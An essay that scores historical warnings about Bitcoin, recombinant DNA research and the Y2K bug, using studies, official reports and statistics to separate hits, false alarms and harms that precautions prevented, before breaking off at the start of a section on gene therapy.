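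*Crypto trading and Bitcoin prices* (Auer, Cornelli and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, used data on more than 200 crypto trading apps in 95 countries from 2015 to 2022. User numbers rose about two months after Bitcoin's price did. The price explained most of the variation in new users, even after the study allowed for global uncertainty and how well each country was governed, so few newcomers seem to have been seeking refuge from bad government. Nearly 40 percent of users were men under 35.

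New buyers also push the price up, so the correlation alone can't show which caused which. Auer and colleagues therefore looked at China's crackdown on mining in mid-2021 and the unrest in Kazakhstan, then a major mining country, in early 2022, both of which moved the price for other reasons. Both times, the number of new users elsewhere followed the price.

The study had no records of individual trades, so it estimated losses by simulation. About 73 percent of users had downloaded their first crypto app when a bitcoin cost more than $20,000, which was above the price in October 2022. Anyone in that group who bought bitcoin only on the day they downloaded the app would have lost money by then. If every user had spent $100 a month starting at download, 81 percent would have lost money, and the median user would have lost $431 of the $900 invested.

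These figures are for one date. Bitcoin passed $100,000 in December 2024, so anyone who had bought it before 2023 and held on was then in profit, though nobody knows how many people did. Some people who downloaded an app may not have bought any coins, and some people bought coins that never recovered.

*Crypto shocks and retail losses* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2023) used blockchain records to examine the two big crashes of 2022. In the days after each crash began, holders of more than 1,000 bitcoins sold, while people with less than one bitcoin bought.

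### What people warned of between 2011 and 2014

Bitcoin's price rose from under $1 in April 2011 to nearly $31 in June, then fell to about $3 by December. Most of the early warnings came soon after this small boom, before the much larger ones that began in 2013.

American officials were worried about digital money before Bitcoin existed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Money Laundering in Digital Currencies* (2008) came out seven months before the first bitcoin. In June 2011 Senators Charles Schumer and Joe Manchin wrote to the attorney general about Bitcoin's use for illegal purposes. Silk Road, a website where people bought drugs with bitcoins, had opened that year. In August an FBI (2011) memo from New York requesting a conference registration fee mentioned that many Bitcoin users had lost most of their savings through a hacked server.

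The FBI's main assessment of Bitcoin, from April 2012, was confidential but leaked within weeks. The Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Bitcoin FBI and FinCEN Weigh In* (2013) summarises its concerns about money laundering, anonymity, and the lack of a central company that could report suspicious customers. At the time, all bitcoins together were worth between $35 million and $44 million. The FBI predicted with "medium confidence" that criminals would soon treat Bitcoin as another way to pay, alongside older services such as WebMoney that they had "little reason to abandon", as quoted by The Daily Dot. According to Digital Transactions, the FBI based its conclusions on cases involving WebMoney and another older service, e-Gold, not on anything that had happened on Bitcoin.

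Other FBI papers from 2012 connected Bitcoin with extremists. According to JPat Brown's *Bitcoin is a potential tool for terrorists, FBI warns in 2012 report*, officials blacked out the reasoning before releasing the papers, so there is no way to assess that claim.

The European Central Bank's *Virtual currency schemes* (2012) gave the widest set of warnings. It covered drug dealing, hacked exchanges and the lack of any regulator, and said that Bitcoin's 2011 price path "resembles a bubble". It warned that the system could collapse if many people tried to sell at once. It also considered whether Bitcoin was a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. It noted that users could get their money out only if others wanted to come in, but that nobody ran the system or promised high returns, and it left the question open.

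Deflation, meaning falling prices, was a more theoretical worry. Bitcoin's software limits the supply to 21 million coins, so if the number of users kept growing, each coin would buy more over time and people would put off spending. The ECB doubted this would matter while so few people used Bitcoin.

Two less noticed passages in the ECB's work proved very relevant to later crypto losses. One describes Ginko Financial, a player-run "bank" in Second Life, an online game with its own currency. Ginko advertised interest of up to 69.7 percent a year and went bankrupt in August 2007, costing players about $750,000. In the other passage, ECB staff speculated that firms might one day take bitcoin deposits, pay interest on them and lend out more than they held.

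Other people expected trouble with the ledger, because anyone who controls most of the mining power can rewrite recent payments and spend the same coins twice. Güring and Grigg (2011), in *Bitcoin & Gresham's Law*, thought the danger came from botnets, networks of hijacked computers whose controllers pay nothing for electricity. They argued that stolen electricity would drive out honest miners and lead to "inevitable collapse".

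Hardly any of this concerned ordinary buyers. GAO, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, found in May 2014 that the government's working groups on virtual currencies had not focused on risks to consumers. One exception was the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets. In July 2013 it warned the public about Ponzi schemes using virtual currencies, after charging a Texan who had promised investors up to 7 percent a week.

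### Failing exchanges, from Mt. Gox to FTX

The best-supported warning came from *Beware the Middleman* (Moore and Christin, 2013), which tracked 40 bitcoin exchanges, the businesses that swap bitcoins for ordinary money and often hold both for their customers. By January 2013, 18 of the 40 (45 percent) had closed. The median exchange had lasted 381 days. Nine of the 40 had suffered a publicly known security breach, and five of those nine had closed. Of the 11 closed exchanges for which Moore and Christin found out what happened to customers' money, five repaid nothing and six claimed to have repaid their customers.

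They then estimated what made an exchange likely to close, using a standard method from medical research on survival:

risk of closing = baseline risk × exp(−0.173 × log₂ of daily trading volume + 0.857 if breached + 0.004 × the country's score for money-laundering controls)

Only trading volume had a statistically significant effect on the risk of closure. Each doubling cut that risk by about 16 percent (exp(−0.173) ≈ 0.84). The effect of a breach looked large, but nine breaches were too few to be sure of it.

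Larger exchanges were less likely to close, but thieves broke into them more often because they held more worth stealing. In a second calculation, a one-year-old exchange trading 275 bitcoins a day had a 20 percent chance of having been breached, compared with 70 percent for one trading 5,570.

Mt. Gox in Tokyo was the biggest exchange, trading over 43,000 bitcoins a day. The same formula gives a one-year-old exchange of that size a 91 percent chance of a breach, but Moore and Christin put Mt. Gox's risk of closing at about half the average. In February 2014 it filed for bankruptcy and said it had lost about 850,000 bitcoins, worth nearly half a billion dollars. It later found 200,000 of them. The study was right about the danger of theft at large exchanges but wrong that Mt. Gox was relatively unlikely to close. Six of the 18 exchanges that had already closed also had below-average risk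 by the model, so it was never a good guide to single firms. Its findings held up for the industry as a whole, with 38 of 80 exchanges (48 percent) closed by March 2015.

In the next boom, in 2017, hundreds of start-ups sold their own coins to the public, often with little more than a website and a plan. Hugo Benedetti and Leonard Kostovetsky found that buyers at the offering price gained an average of 179 percent by the first day of trading, which attracted buyers to later offerings. They also found that only 44 percent of the start-ups were still active on Twitter in the fifth month after their sale. Some were frauds from the start. US prosecutors say that BitConnect, which sold its own coin and promised profits from a trading robot, took about $2.4 billion from investors before it closed in January 2018.

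The boom of 2020 and 2021 produced the deposit-takers that the ECB's staff had imagined. TerraUSD was a coin meant to stay at $1, and a linked service paid depositors almost 20 percent a year. Owners could always exchange one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of a second coin, Luna. When they lost confidence in May 2022, they exchanged so many that the software issued trillions of new Luna, and both coins became almost worthless.

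FTX was a famous crypto exchange that advertised during the Super Bowl in February 2022, when a bitcoin cost about $42,000. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been passing customers' deposits to his own trading firm. When customers rushed to withdraw in November, about $8 billion was missing. Bankman-Fried is serving 25 years for fraud. Most customers have since recovered the dollar value their accounts had in November 2022, plus interest, but they missed the later rise in crypto prices.

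Cornelli and colleagues report that crypto's market value fell by over $450 billion after Terra's collapse and by another $200 billion after FTX's. These figures overstate what people lost, because market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins in existence. If a coin's creator keeps 999 coins and sells one to Carla for $10,000, the coins have a market value of $10 million. If the price then falls to zero, market value drops by $10 million, but Carla loses only the $10,000 she paid.

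### Crime

The FBI was right that criminals would use Bitcoin. In October 2013 it closed Silk Road, a market that had handled about $183 million in drug sales, according to prosecutors. Larger markets replaced it. The Russian-language market Hydra took in about $5.2 billion from 2015 until German police shut it in 2022, according to the US Justice Department.

The FBI was less accurate about anonymity. Bitcoin's ledger is public and permanent, so once investigators connect one address to a person, they can follow the money for years. In 2022, US officials seized bitcoins then worth $3.6 billion that a hacker had stolen from an exchange in 2016.

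Bitcoin also made ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, much more profitable. Two cryptographers, Adam Young and Moti Yung, described this kind of extortion in 1996 and pointed out that electronic money would suit it, but their warning was about encryption and came 13 years before Bitcoin. The criminals behind CryptoLocker began demanding bitcoins in September 2013, about 17 months after the FBI called Bitcoin one payment option among several.

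Official ransomware figures vary widely. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists about 3,600 complaints with losses of $32 million. The Record puts the 2024 total lower, at just over $12 million. The FBI says its figure normally excludes lost business, wages and repairs, and that some victims report no amount. Banks and other firms reported $734 million in ransomware payments for 2024 to the US Treasury, which is probably much closer to the true total.

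North Korea has carried out the largest single thefts. The FBI blamed it for taking about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. United Nations investigators were already looking into 58 suspected North Korean attacks on crypto companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion, and reported that the money helps pay for weapons. In 2013, Moore and Christin could have predicted that thieves would target the biggest exchanges, but no public warning of the time, including theirs, covered a state stealing to pay for weapons.

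Ordinary investment fraud costs Americans more than all of these. The Internet Crime Complaint Center logged 181,565 complaints involving cryptocurrency in 2025, with losses of $11.37 billion, or 54 percent of all losses reported to it. Losses in 2024 were $9.2 billion, according to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026). Losses through crypto cash machines rose from $246 million to $389 million.

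Fake crypto investments accounted for $7.2 billion of the $11.37 billion. A stranger contacts the victim by text, dating app or advertisement, and later introduces them to a trading platform that the criminals control. The platform shows large profits, and the criminals sometimes offer loans so that the victim can put in more. When the victim tries to withdraw money, the criminals ask for taxes and fees, and then disappear. The FBI says that organised gangs in Southeast Asia run most of these operations, using trafficked people as forced labour. Nobody in 2012 seems to have foreseen this forced labour.

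The FBI's total for crypto losses covers every complaint that involves cryptocurrency, including those from people who paid a fake support technician in bitcoin. Some of them would otherwise have lost the money by bank transfer. The losses also don't simply follow the price. They rose 45 percent in 2023, to $5.6 billion, although Bitcoin's average price was about the same as in 2022. During the booms, millions of people came to believe that ordinary savers had made fortunes in crypto, and swindlers could still use that belief after the price had dropped.

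### Electricity

Miners can afford to spend on electricity roughly what they earn, so a higher bitcoin price leads directly to higher electricity use. In May 2012 they received about 7,200 new bitcoins a day, worth about $37,000 at $5.10 each. By November 2021 the software had cut the reward to 900 bitcoins a day, but at $69,000 each these were worth $62 million, nearly 1,700 times as much.

The International Energy Agency estimated that cryptocurrencies used about 110 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022, or 0.4 percent of the world's total. Hal Finney, who received the first bitcoin payment, foresaw the problem. He wrote on Twitter in January 2009 that he was thinking about how to reduce carbon emissions if Bitcoin became widespread, but very few people saw the post. The harm is partly avoidable, because Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, changed how it validates transactions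 in 2022 and cut its electricity use by more than 99 percent.

### The defenders' case

Crypto's defenders say critics overlook its uses when they count its crimes. People in countries with high inflation can hold stablecoins, tokens designed to keep the value of a dollar, without an American bank account. Sending them abroad can be faster and cheaper than a bank transfer. Ukraine's government raised tens of millions of dollars in crypto within weeks of Russia's invasion in 2022.

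They also point out that criminals mostly use ordinary money. The US Treasury's 2024 money laundering assessment found that criminals launder far less through virtual assets than through traditional currency and methods. The ECB noted in 2012 that people also use cash for drug deals and tax evasion, and that thieves steal it too.

Both arguments have some merit, but payments have been a small part of crypto use. Lester Coleman's *European Central Bank Report Examines Growth In Virtual Currencies* quotes the bank's 2015 figures of about 69,000 bitcoin transactions a day worldwide and 274 million non-cash payments a day in the European Union, or roughly one bitcoin transaction for every 4,000 of those payments. In a Federal Reserve survey, 7 percent of American adults had held or used cryptocurrency in 2023, and only about 1 percent had bought something with it. Stablecoins have grown a great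 deal since then, so the defenders may yet turn out to be right about payments.

The comparison with ordinary money is a good response to the warnings about laundering, but a much weaker one to the losses of people's savings. If crypto carries a tiny share of all payments but is involved in more than half of the fraud losses reported to the FBI, it is much riskier per dollar than a bank transfer, even allowing for how broadly the FBI labels losses as crypto-related.

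### Scoring the warnings

| Warning | Area of life | Mechanism | Victims | Size | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use Bitcoin to trade and launder (FBI, 2012) | Right | Partly right; police could trace many coins | Not named | Too small | Right | Hit |
| Exchanges fail and customers lose deposits (Moore and Christin) | Right | Right | Right | Right about the share that close | Right | Hit |
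| Ponzi schemes use virtual currency (SEC, 2013) | Right | Partly right; fake platforms came later | Right | Not given | Right | Hit |
| Price collapses, hurting only users (ECB) | Right | Right | Partly right | Too small | Not given | Hit |
| Hoarding leads to deflation (reported by the ECB) | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Not given | False alarm |
| Stolen electricity destroys Bitcoin (Güring and Grigg) | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Not given | False alarm |

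It is slightly unfair to mark the deflation warning wrong. People did hoard their bitcoins, as the theory predicted, but hardly anybody earned wages or set prices in them, so there was no bitcoin economy for the hoarding to damage. Botnets lost their advantage in 2013, when companies began selling chips built only for mining, which hijacked home computers couldn't match. Attackers have rewritten the ledgers of smaller coins, including Bitcoin Gold in 2018, by controlling most of the mining power for a few hours, but nobody has done this to Bitcoin.

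The ECB's staff expected Bitcoin's users to bear the risks unless many more people joined. Many more did, but Cornelli and colleagues found that the crashes of 2022 had little effect on share prices or wider financial conditions. But crypto has also harmed some who never owned any, such as hospitals locked by ransomware.

### Knowledge of bubbles and knowledge of the technology

Someone who had studied financial bubbles but knew nothing about blockchains would have predicted crypto's harms quite well. Charles Kindleberger's *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (1978) describes insiders selling to outsiders near the top and swindles multiplying while prices rise. Both had happened again in the dot-com boom, not long before crypto appeared.

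In 1998 and 1999 a company could raise its share price by adding ".com" to its name. Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau found that shares in such companies gained about 74 percent more than expected in the ten days around the announcement, whether or not the business had much to do with the internet. In December 2017 the soft drinks company Long Island Iced Tea renamed itself Long Blockchain, and its shares nearly tripled in a day.

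The buyers and sellers in the dot-com bubble were similar too. Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel found that hedge funds held many technology shares as prices rose and reduced their holdings in particular companies before those companies' prices fell. Robin Greenwood and Nagel found that the youngest fund managers bought the most technology shares at the peak. Large bitcoin holders and young app users behaved in much the same way twenty years later. One difference is that some dot-com companies went on to earn money. Amazon had customers, so its shares recovered many times over after losing more than 90 percent of their value.

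The warnings that came true mostly rested on precedents: e-Gold for the FBI, failed exchanges for Moore and Christin, and ordinary Ponzi schemes for the SEC. Güring and Grigg reasoned from how mining works and were wrong. This is consistent with Wise's finding that knowledge of a specific field did little to make predictions more accurate. But six warnings, picked with hindsight, can't establish a rule. The deflation warning came from general economics and also failed, while Young and Yung foresaw ransomware because they understood encryption, which studying past bubbles would not have taught them.

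Experts on bubbles are also poor at timing them. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, asked in December 1996 whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed up share prices. The Nasdaq kept rising for more than three years, but by October 2002 it was lower than on the day he spoke. The economist Robert Shiller called Bitcoin a bubble in January 2014, when it cost about $800. Within a year it had fallen to around $200, but by late 2021 it had reached $69,000.

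Anyone who ignored the ECB and bought bitcoin at the May 2012 price could have sold it in November 2021 for about 13,500 times as much. Very few people were in a position to do so. Auer and colleagues counted about 119,000 daily users of crypto apps in August 2015 and more than 32 million when the price peaked.

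## Recombinant DNA and the Y2K bug: warnings that changed what happened

Almost nobody acted on the early warnings about crypto, so later events could show which of them were right. A warning that people act on is harder to judge, because their response can prevent the harm that would have shown it was right.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that some danger is real, and that precautions would stop it nine times out of ten if it were. Everyone takes the precautions and nothing happens. That result had a 90 percent chance if the danger was real and a 100 percent chance if it wasn't, so the chance that it was real falls only from 50 to 47 percent (0.45 ÷ 0.95). Now suppose one town had taken no precautions, and a real danger would have struck it nine times out of ten. If nothing happens there either, the chance falls to 8 percent (0.045 ÷ 0.545).

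Biologists warned about recombinant DNA in the 1970s, and computer specialists warned about the Y2K bug in the 1990s. Both warnings led to a large response, and little harm followed.

### The 1974 moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object because he feared that the bacteria might settle in people's intestines, carrying the virus's genes. Berg dropped that experiment.

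Two years later Herbert Boyer described a method that made it far easier to join DNA from any two organisms. Worried colleagues asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the Academy put Berg in charge of a committee. In July 1974 the committee called for a voluntary pause on two types of experiment, according to the historian Doogab Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025). One type added antibiotic resistance to bacteria that didn't already have it. The other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another.

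The recombinant DNA moratorium was the first of its kind that scientists in any discipline had adopted voluntarily, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Everyone seems to have obeyed it, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wanted a precedent for managing risks from AI.

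### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether the pause should end. Few of them knew much about infectious disease. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had worked with germs that cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience.

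Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, argued for "biological containment", the use of bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside a laboratory. On the last morning the participants agreed to resume most work under safeguards. Only four or five voted against the final statement, including James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the 1974 call for a pause.

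In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the organisers recommended that containment match the estimated risk, start strict, and change as evidence came in. They asked scientists to defer a few experiments, including any with DNA from highly dangerous germs or with genes for toxins. They also wrote that many of the hazards might turn out to be "less serious and/or less probable than we now suspect".

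The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, adopted the provisional statement at once as interim rules and published detailed guidelines in mid-1976. The guidelines' four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, roughly matched the four from Asilomar.

| 1976 level | Asilomar's estimate of risk | Main requirements at Asilomar |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection |
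| P2 | Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; staff only; safety cabinets for work that makes fine droplets |
| P3 | Moderate | Gloves; filters on vacuum lines; air pressure kept below that outside |
| P4 | High | Airlocks; a change of clothes; a shower on leaving; filtered or burned exhaust air |

The guidelines added three levels of biological containment. EK1 meant K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 required a weakened strain in which no more than one cell in 100 million would keep the new DNA alive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required tests in animals and people to confirm this. A scientist who wanted to copy random pieces of monkey DNA needed P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3, and few universities had such laboratories.

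### What the tests measured

For an epidemic to start, K-12 would have to escape, survive in a person's gut, and then either cause disease itself or pass its new genes to a bacterium that could. Scientists tested these steps separately.

Anderson and another British researcher, William Smith, fed K-12 to human volunteers to measure its survival and gene transfer. The bacteria disappeared within days and passed on plasmids rarely, if at all. The two researchers presented their evidence at Asilomar, but the participants had little time to absorb it.

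In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether K-12 could become dangerous. Researchers had already tried to make it dangerous by adding genes from disease-causing bacteria. They had never produced a fully harmful strain, and an accident was even less likely to produce one. The specialists concluded that laboratory work of this sort could not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ.

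Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of the NIH ran an experiment close to the one Berg had abandoned. In a P4 laboratory, they put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12, then gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. Live bacteria carrying a single copy of the virus's DNA infected none of the mice. Some preparations with two copies joined end to end did infect mice, but far less efficiently than the virus itself. Critics replied that even a weak infection by this route was new.

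Biologists also discovered in 1977 that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove. K-12 therefore usually can't make a working protein from a random piece of animal DNA.

According to Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, the agency did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. By the early 1980s, scientists could do most K-12 work at P1. Grace reports wide agreement that the research turned out to be fairly safe, but less agreement on whether scientists should have known that in 1975.

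Grace also found that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed, so the precautions would have protected people less well than planned if the danger had been real. The rules were useful regardless of the danger, because many biologists had entered the field without learning to handle microbes safely, and the rules made them learn.

### What Asilomar left out

The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda at Asilomar. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) quotes one of them, David Baltimore, telling the meeting that recombinant DNA was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" and that they were not there to discuss that use. A working group on plasmids had asked for a treaty banning the military use of altered microbes. Berg replaced its request with a sentence saying that some experiments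 should not be done with the containment then available.

Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that the Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the Asilomar meeting. The Soviet Union joined the convention but continued a secret programme, begun before Asilomar, to develop weapons using recombinant DNA. Cobb writes that the programme succeeded. Baltimore later told Grace that natural germs still make more promising weapons than artificial ones.

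The organisers wrote only one sentence about commercial use, warning that serious problems might arise when industry, medicine and agriculture used the methods on a large scale. Stanford had applied for a patent on the main technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. The NIH rules bound only researchers the agency funded, though companies generally chose to follow them. The historian Sheldon Krimsky complained that the participants had assessed only the experiments they wanted to do. The participants did not discuss gene therapy or modified crops.

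They also excluded the genetic engineering of people. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent an open letter saying that biologists could not regulate the work wisely alone. Brenner later said that most people read the letter and threw it away. The public took part anyway when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research and set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) argues that local rules around Boston helped the biotechnology industry operate there, which few of the scientists who feared regulation would have expected.

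About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* lists weapons, artificial intelligence and the release of modified organisms among the topics. The organisers invited many young researchers, and a participant writing for ISAAA AfriCenter noted that Africa, absent in 1975, had delegates this time. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that the discussions led to 27 "entreaties" on how to govern biotechnology, which the university has archived.

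Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told a reporter for Michigan Public (2025) that he no longer thinks researchers alone should have a say. He also doubted that a meeting like the one in 1975 could work now that the tools are cheap and widespread. Campaigners were harsher. In a statement that CSNN (2025) reposted, the Canadian Biotechnology Action Network and its allies warned against letting scientists regulate their own research. An article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society called that meeting's reputation "near-mythic".

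Another critic wrote in Biosafety Now's *spineless again* that participants agreed on limits for weapons and for "mirror life", bacteria built from mirror images of natural molecules. The critic called mirror life an easy target and complained that experiments creating new human viruses were harder to raise. A broader meeting in 1975 would probably have spent longer on weapons and commerce, but its members would not have known any more about how K-12 behaves in the gut.

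### What people expected of Y2K

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, such as 75 for 1975. In 2000, a program calculating the age of a loan made in 1995 would subtract 95 from 00 and get minus 95 years instead of five. Such code was widespread by the mid-1990s.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, predicted in 1998 that Y2K was likely to cause significant economic damage in the short term. According to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*, Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired a special committee on the problem, said in June that year that he didn't know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a worldwide recession, a range that covered almost any outcome.

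Bennett's Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem was more specific in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999). It expected the worst effects abroad and reported that half of smaller firms and 90 percent of doctors' offices had not begun repairs. Specialists forecast that 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips, found in lifts, power stations and medical equipment, would fail. Some people stored food to prepare for the end of civilisation. The U.S. Department of Commerce, however, expected no lasting effect on the economy.

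Americans spent about $100 billion on Y2K repairs, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. Estimates of worldwide spending ran from about $300 billion to $500 billion. These figures are rough, partly because organisations counted new computers they would have bought soon anyway.

On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) lists faults from dozens of countries, though the committee's staff could not confirm each one. A bank's error delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day. An American spy satellite system lost some of its capacity. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down, and a failed boiler pump left 8,900 people in the Russian Far East without heat.

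The worst known harm from the Y2K bug went unnoticed until May 2000. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated pregnant women's ages, and 154 women received false estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Four of the women wrongly classed as low-risk were carrying babies with the condition.

### Countries and firms that prepared little

Italy was the best-known laggard. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) notes that Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and that its head thought only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. In November 1999 a British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks. The failures Italy then reported included courthouse computers in Naples and Venice and the systems of about 20 small towns. Eastern European countries had prepared even less and came through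 just as well.

This surprised the people who had done the repairs. Maggie Parent, who represented Morgan Stanley in an international banking group, said, "We expected there to be some significant blowouts" (Cult Education Institute, *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*).

Quiggin, an Australian economist who had doubted the Y2K warnings before 2000, concludes that organisations wasted most of the money they spent preparing. He thinks they should have fixed only a few critical systems in advance and repaired the rest as they broke, an approach called "fix on failure". Many American small businesses seem to have done this.

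Defenders of the spending reply that the countries that lagged behind faced less risk and had more help than it seemed. A writer in The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that poorer countries relied less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong. The Senate committee added that many countries did a lot of work in the last two months of 1999, using tools and experience from the countries that had started first. Some turned their clocks back. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) described work in more than 170 countries.

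Quiggin finds the first argument absurd for Italy, which was full of computers. He adds that countries with the oldest systems should have had the most trouble, and asks why Australia didn't wait too if late starters could borrow everyone else's repairs. These are good points about cost, but they are weaker evidence that the bug was harmless, because a country that copies repairs at the last minute has still made repairs, and someone had to work them out first.

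Some problems also went unreported. The committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the international centre, although reliable news services had described faults in many of them. Bennett blamed embarrassment, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Countries could hide many billing errors this way, but not a national blackout.

Comparing firms that used the same software gives clearer evidence than comparing whole countries. American shops that had not installed a free upgrade to CyberCash, a card payment program, charged customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland that had skipped an upgrade couldn't open its accounts. In Kazakhstan, lifts and air conditioning failed in government buildings that lacked the manufacturer's upgrade. The bug was real, but the trouble it caused in these cases was modest and repairable.

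### Telling a prevented harm from a false alarm

To judge whether a warning prevented harm, it helps to look at what happened to people who took no precautions, at near misses, and at later tests of the mechanism that people feared.

No laboratory is known to have defied the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, so at first there were no unrestricted laboratories to compare with. That changed when the NIH relaxed its rules. Thousands of laboratories then used only basic precautions for experiments that the 1976 guidelines had restricted, and no epidemic followed. This is strong evidence about the risk of those experiments, but it covers only the ones that officials had judged safe enough to release from the stricter rules. Researchers still handle the most dangerous germs under tight containment.

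Polio vaccine grown in monkey cells had earlier exposed people to SV40 itself by accident. A survey in 1961 and 1962 found antibodies to the virus in many recipients. Later studies of vaccinated people have not shown a clear rise in cancer. This is reassuring about the virus, but it does not show whether a gut bacterium carrying its genes would be safe.

Y2K produced many near misses, in which the feared harm began and then stopped short. Quiggin cites surveys in which over 70 percent of companies said they had experienced Y2K faults before the rollover, and the public noticed almost none of them. In Charlotte, North Carolina, the emergency telephone system broke down during tests three days before the new year. Without the tests, it might have failed at the rollover.

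Quiggin draws the opposite lesson from the faults of 1999. Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of failures would come that year and 65 percent in or after January 2000. Quiggin saw no reports of critical systems failing in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was also zero. But if the expected number for 1999 had been three, there would still have been a 5 percent chance of seeing none. Five or six more would then have been expected from January 2000 on (3 × 65 ÷ 35). Organisations were also repairing systems throughout 1999, which lowered the count. Quiggin had good grounds to doubt a collapse but weaker grounds to rule out a few serious failures.

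No comparable near miss with recombinant K-12 is known. Unmodified germs escaped from laboratories in those years, and smallpox from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, killed a woman in 1978. A large K-12 outbreak would have been hard to overlook, but a few mild infections could easily have been missed.

Tests of the mechanism were decisive for K-12, and nearly so for embedded chips. Analysts of tests in the last three months of 1999 predicted that one in 100,000 chips would fail. The earlier forecast was at least 2,000 times higher. Before the rollover, an article in The New York Review of Books had explained why so few would fail. Most chips count hours or days of use and don't track the year. Quiggin adds that a chip that did depend on the date would fail whenever it lost power. Engineers could have tested a sample of chips before organisations had spent most of the money.

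| Warning | Verdict | How far the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory *E. coli* carrying new genes starts an epidemic | False alarm | Strongly for K-12; hardly at all for the most dangerous experiments |
| Governments use recombinant DNA for weapons | Partly a hit | The Soviet programme is well documented, but nobody is known to have used such a weapon |
| Date errors disrupt bills, payrolls and records | Prevented harm | Strongly; the errors occurred where firms skipped the repairs |
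| Embedded chips shut down power and transport | False alarm | Strongly; tests found very few faulty chips |
| Y2K causes a worldwide recession | Undecided, probably a false alarm | Moderately; laggards escaped, but with help |

Even where the Y2K warning was right, the response may have been too large. Quiggin points out that managers risked a lawsuit if they left a system alone and it failed, but if they repaired too much, they could credit the repairs for the quiet new year. The Senate committee called the spending justified. But Quiggin found no serious study of costs and benefits by either the American or the Australian government, so nobody knows how much of the $100 billion went to repairs that prevented failures.

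## Gene therapy, modified crops and genetic tests: known risks and unexpected ones

Gene therapy and modified crops became common in the 1990s, when doctors also began offering tests for many inherited diseases. Neither gene therapy nor modified crops had come up at Asilomar. The public feared that modified food would make people ill and that insurers would turn away people with genes linked to disease. Most of the harm took other forms, and specialists had described much of it in advance.

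### What gene therapy promised

Gene therapy treats a disease by adding working genes to a patient's cells. In September 1990 doctors at the NIH treated Ashanthi DeSilva, a four-year-old whose immune system had failed because she lacked an enzyme called ADA. They took some of her white blood cells, added the missing gene and returned the cells to her. She did well, but she was also taking the enzyme as a drug, so nobody could tell how much the gene had helped.

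Large drug firms scrambled to buy or invest in gene therapy companies anyway, according to a financial analyst in Time's *Has Gene Therapy Stalled?*. In January 1999 W. French Anderson, who had led the DeSilva trial, told the same magazine that within twenty years virtually every disease would have a gene therapy among its treatments.

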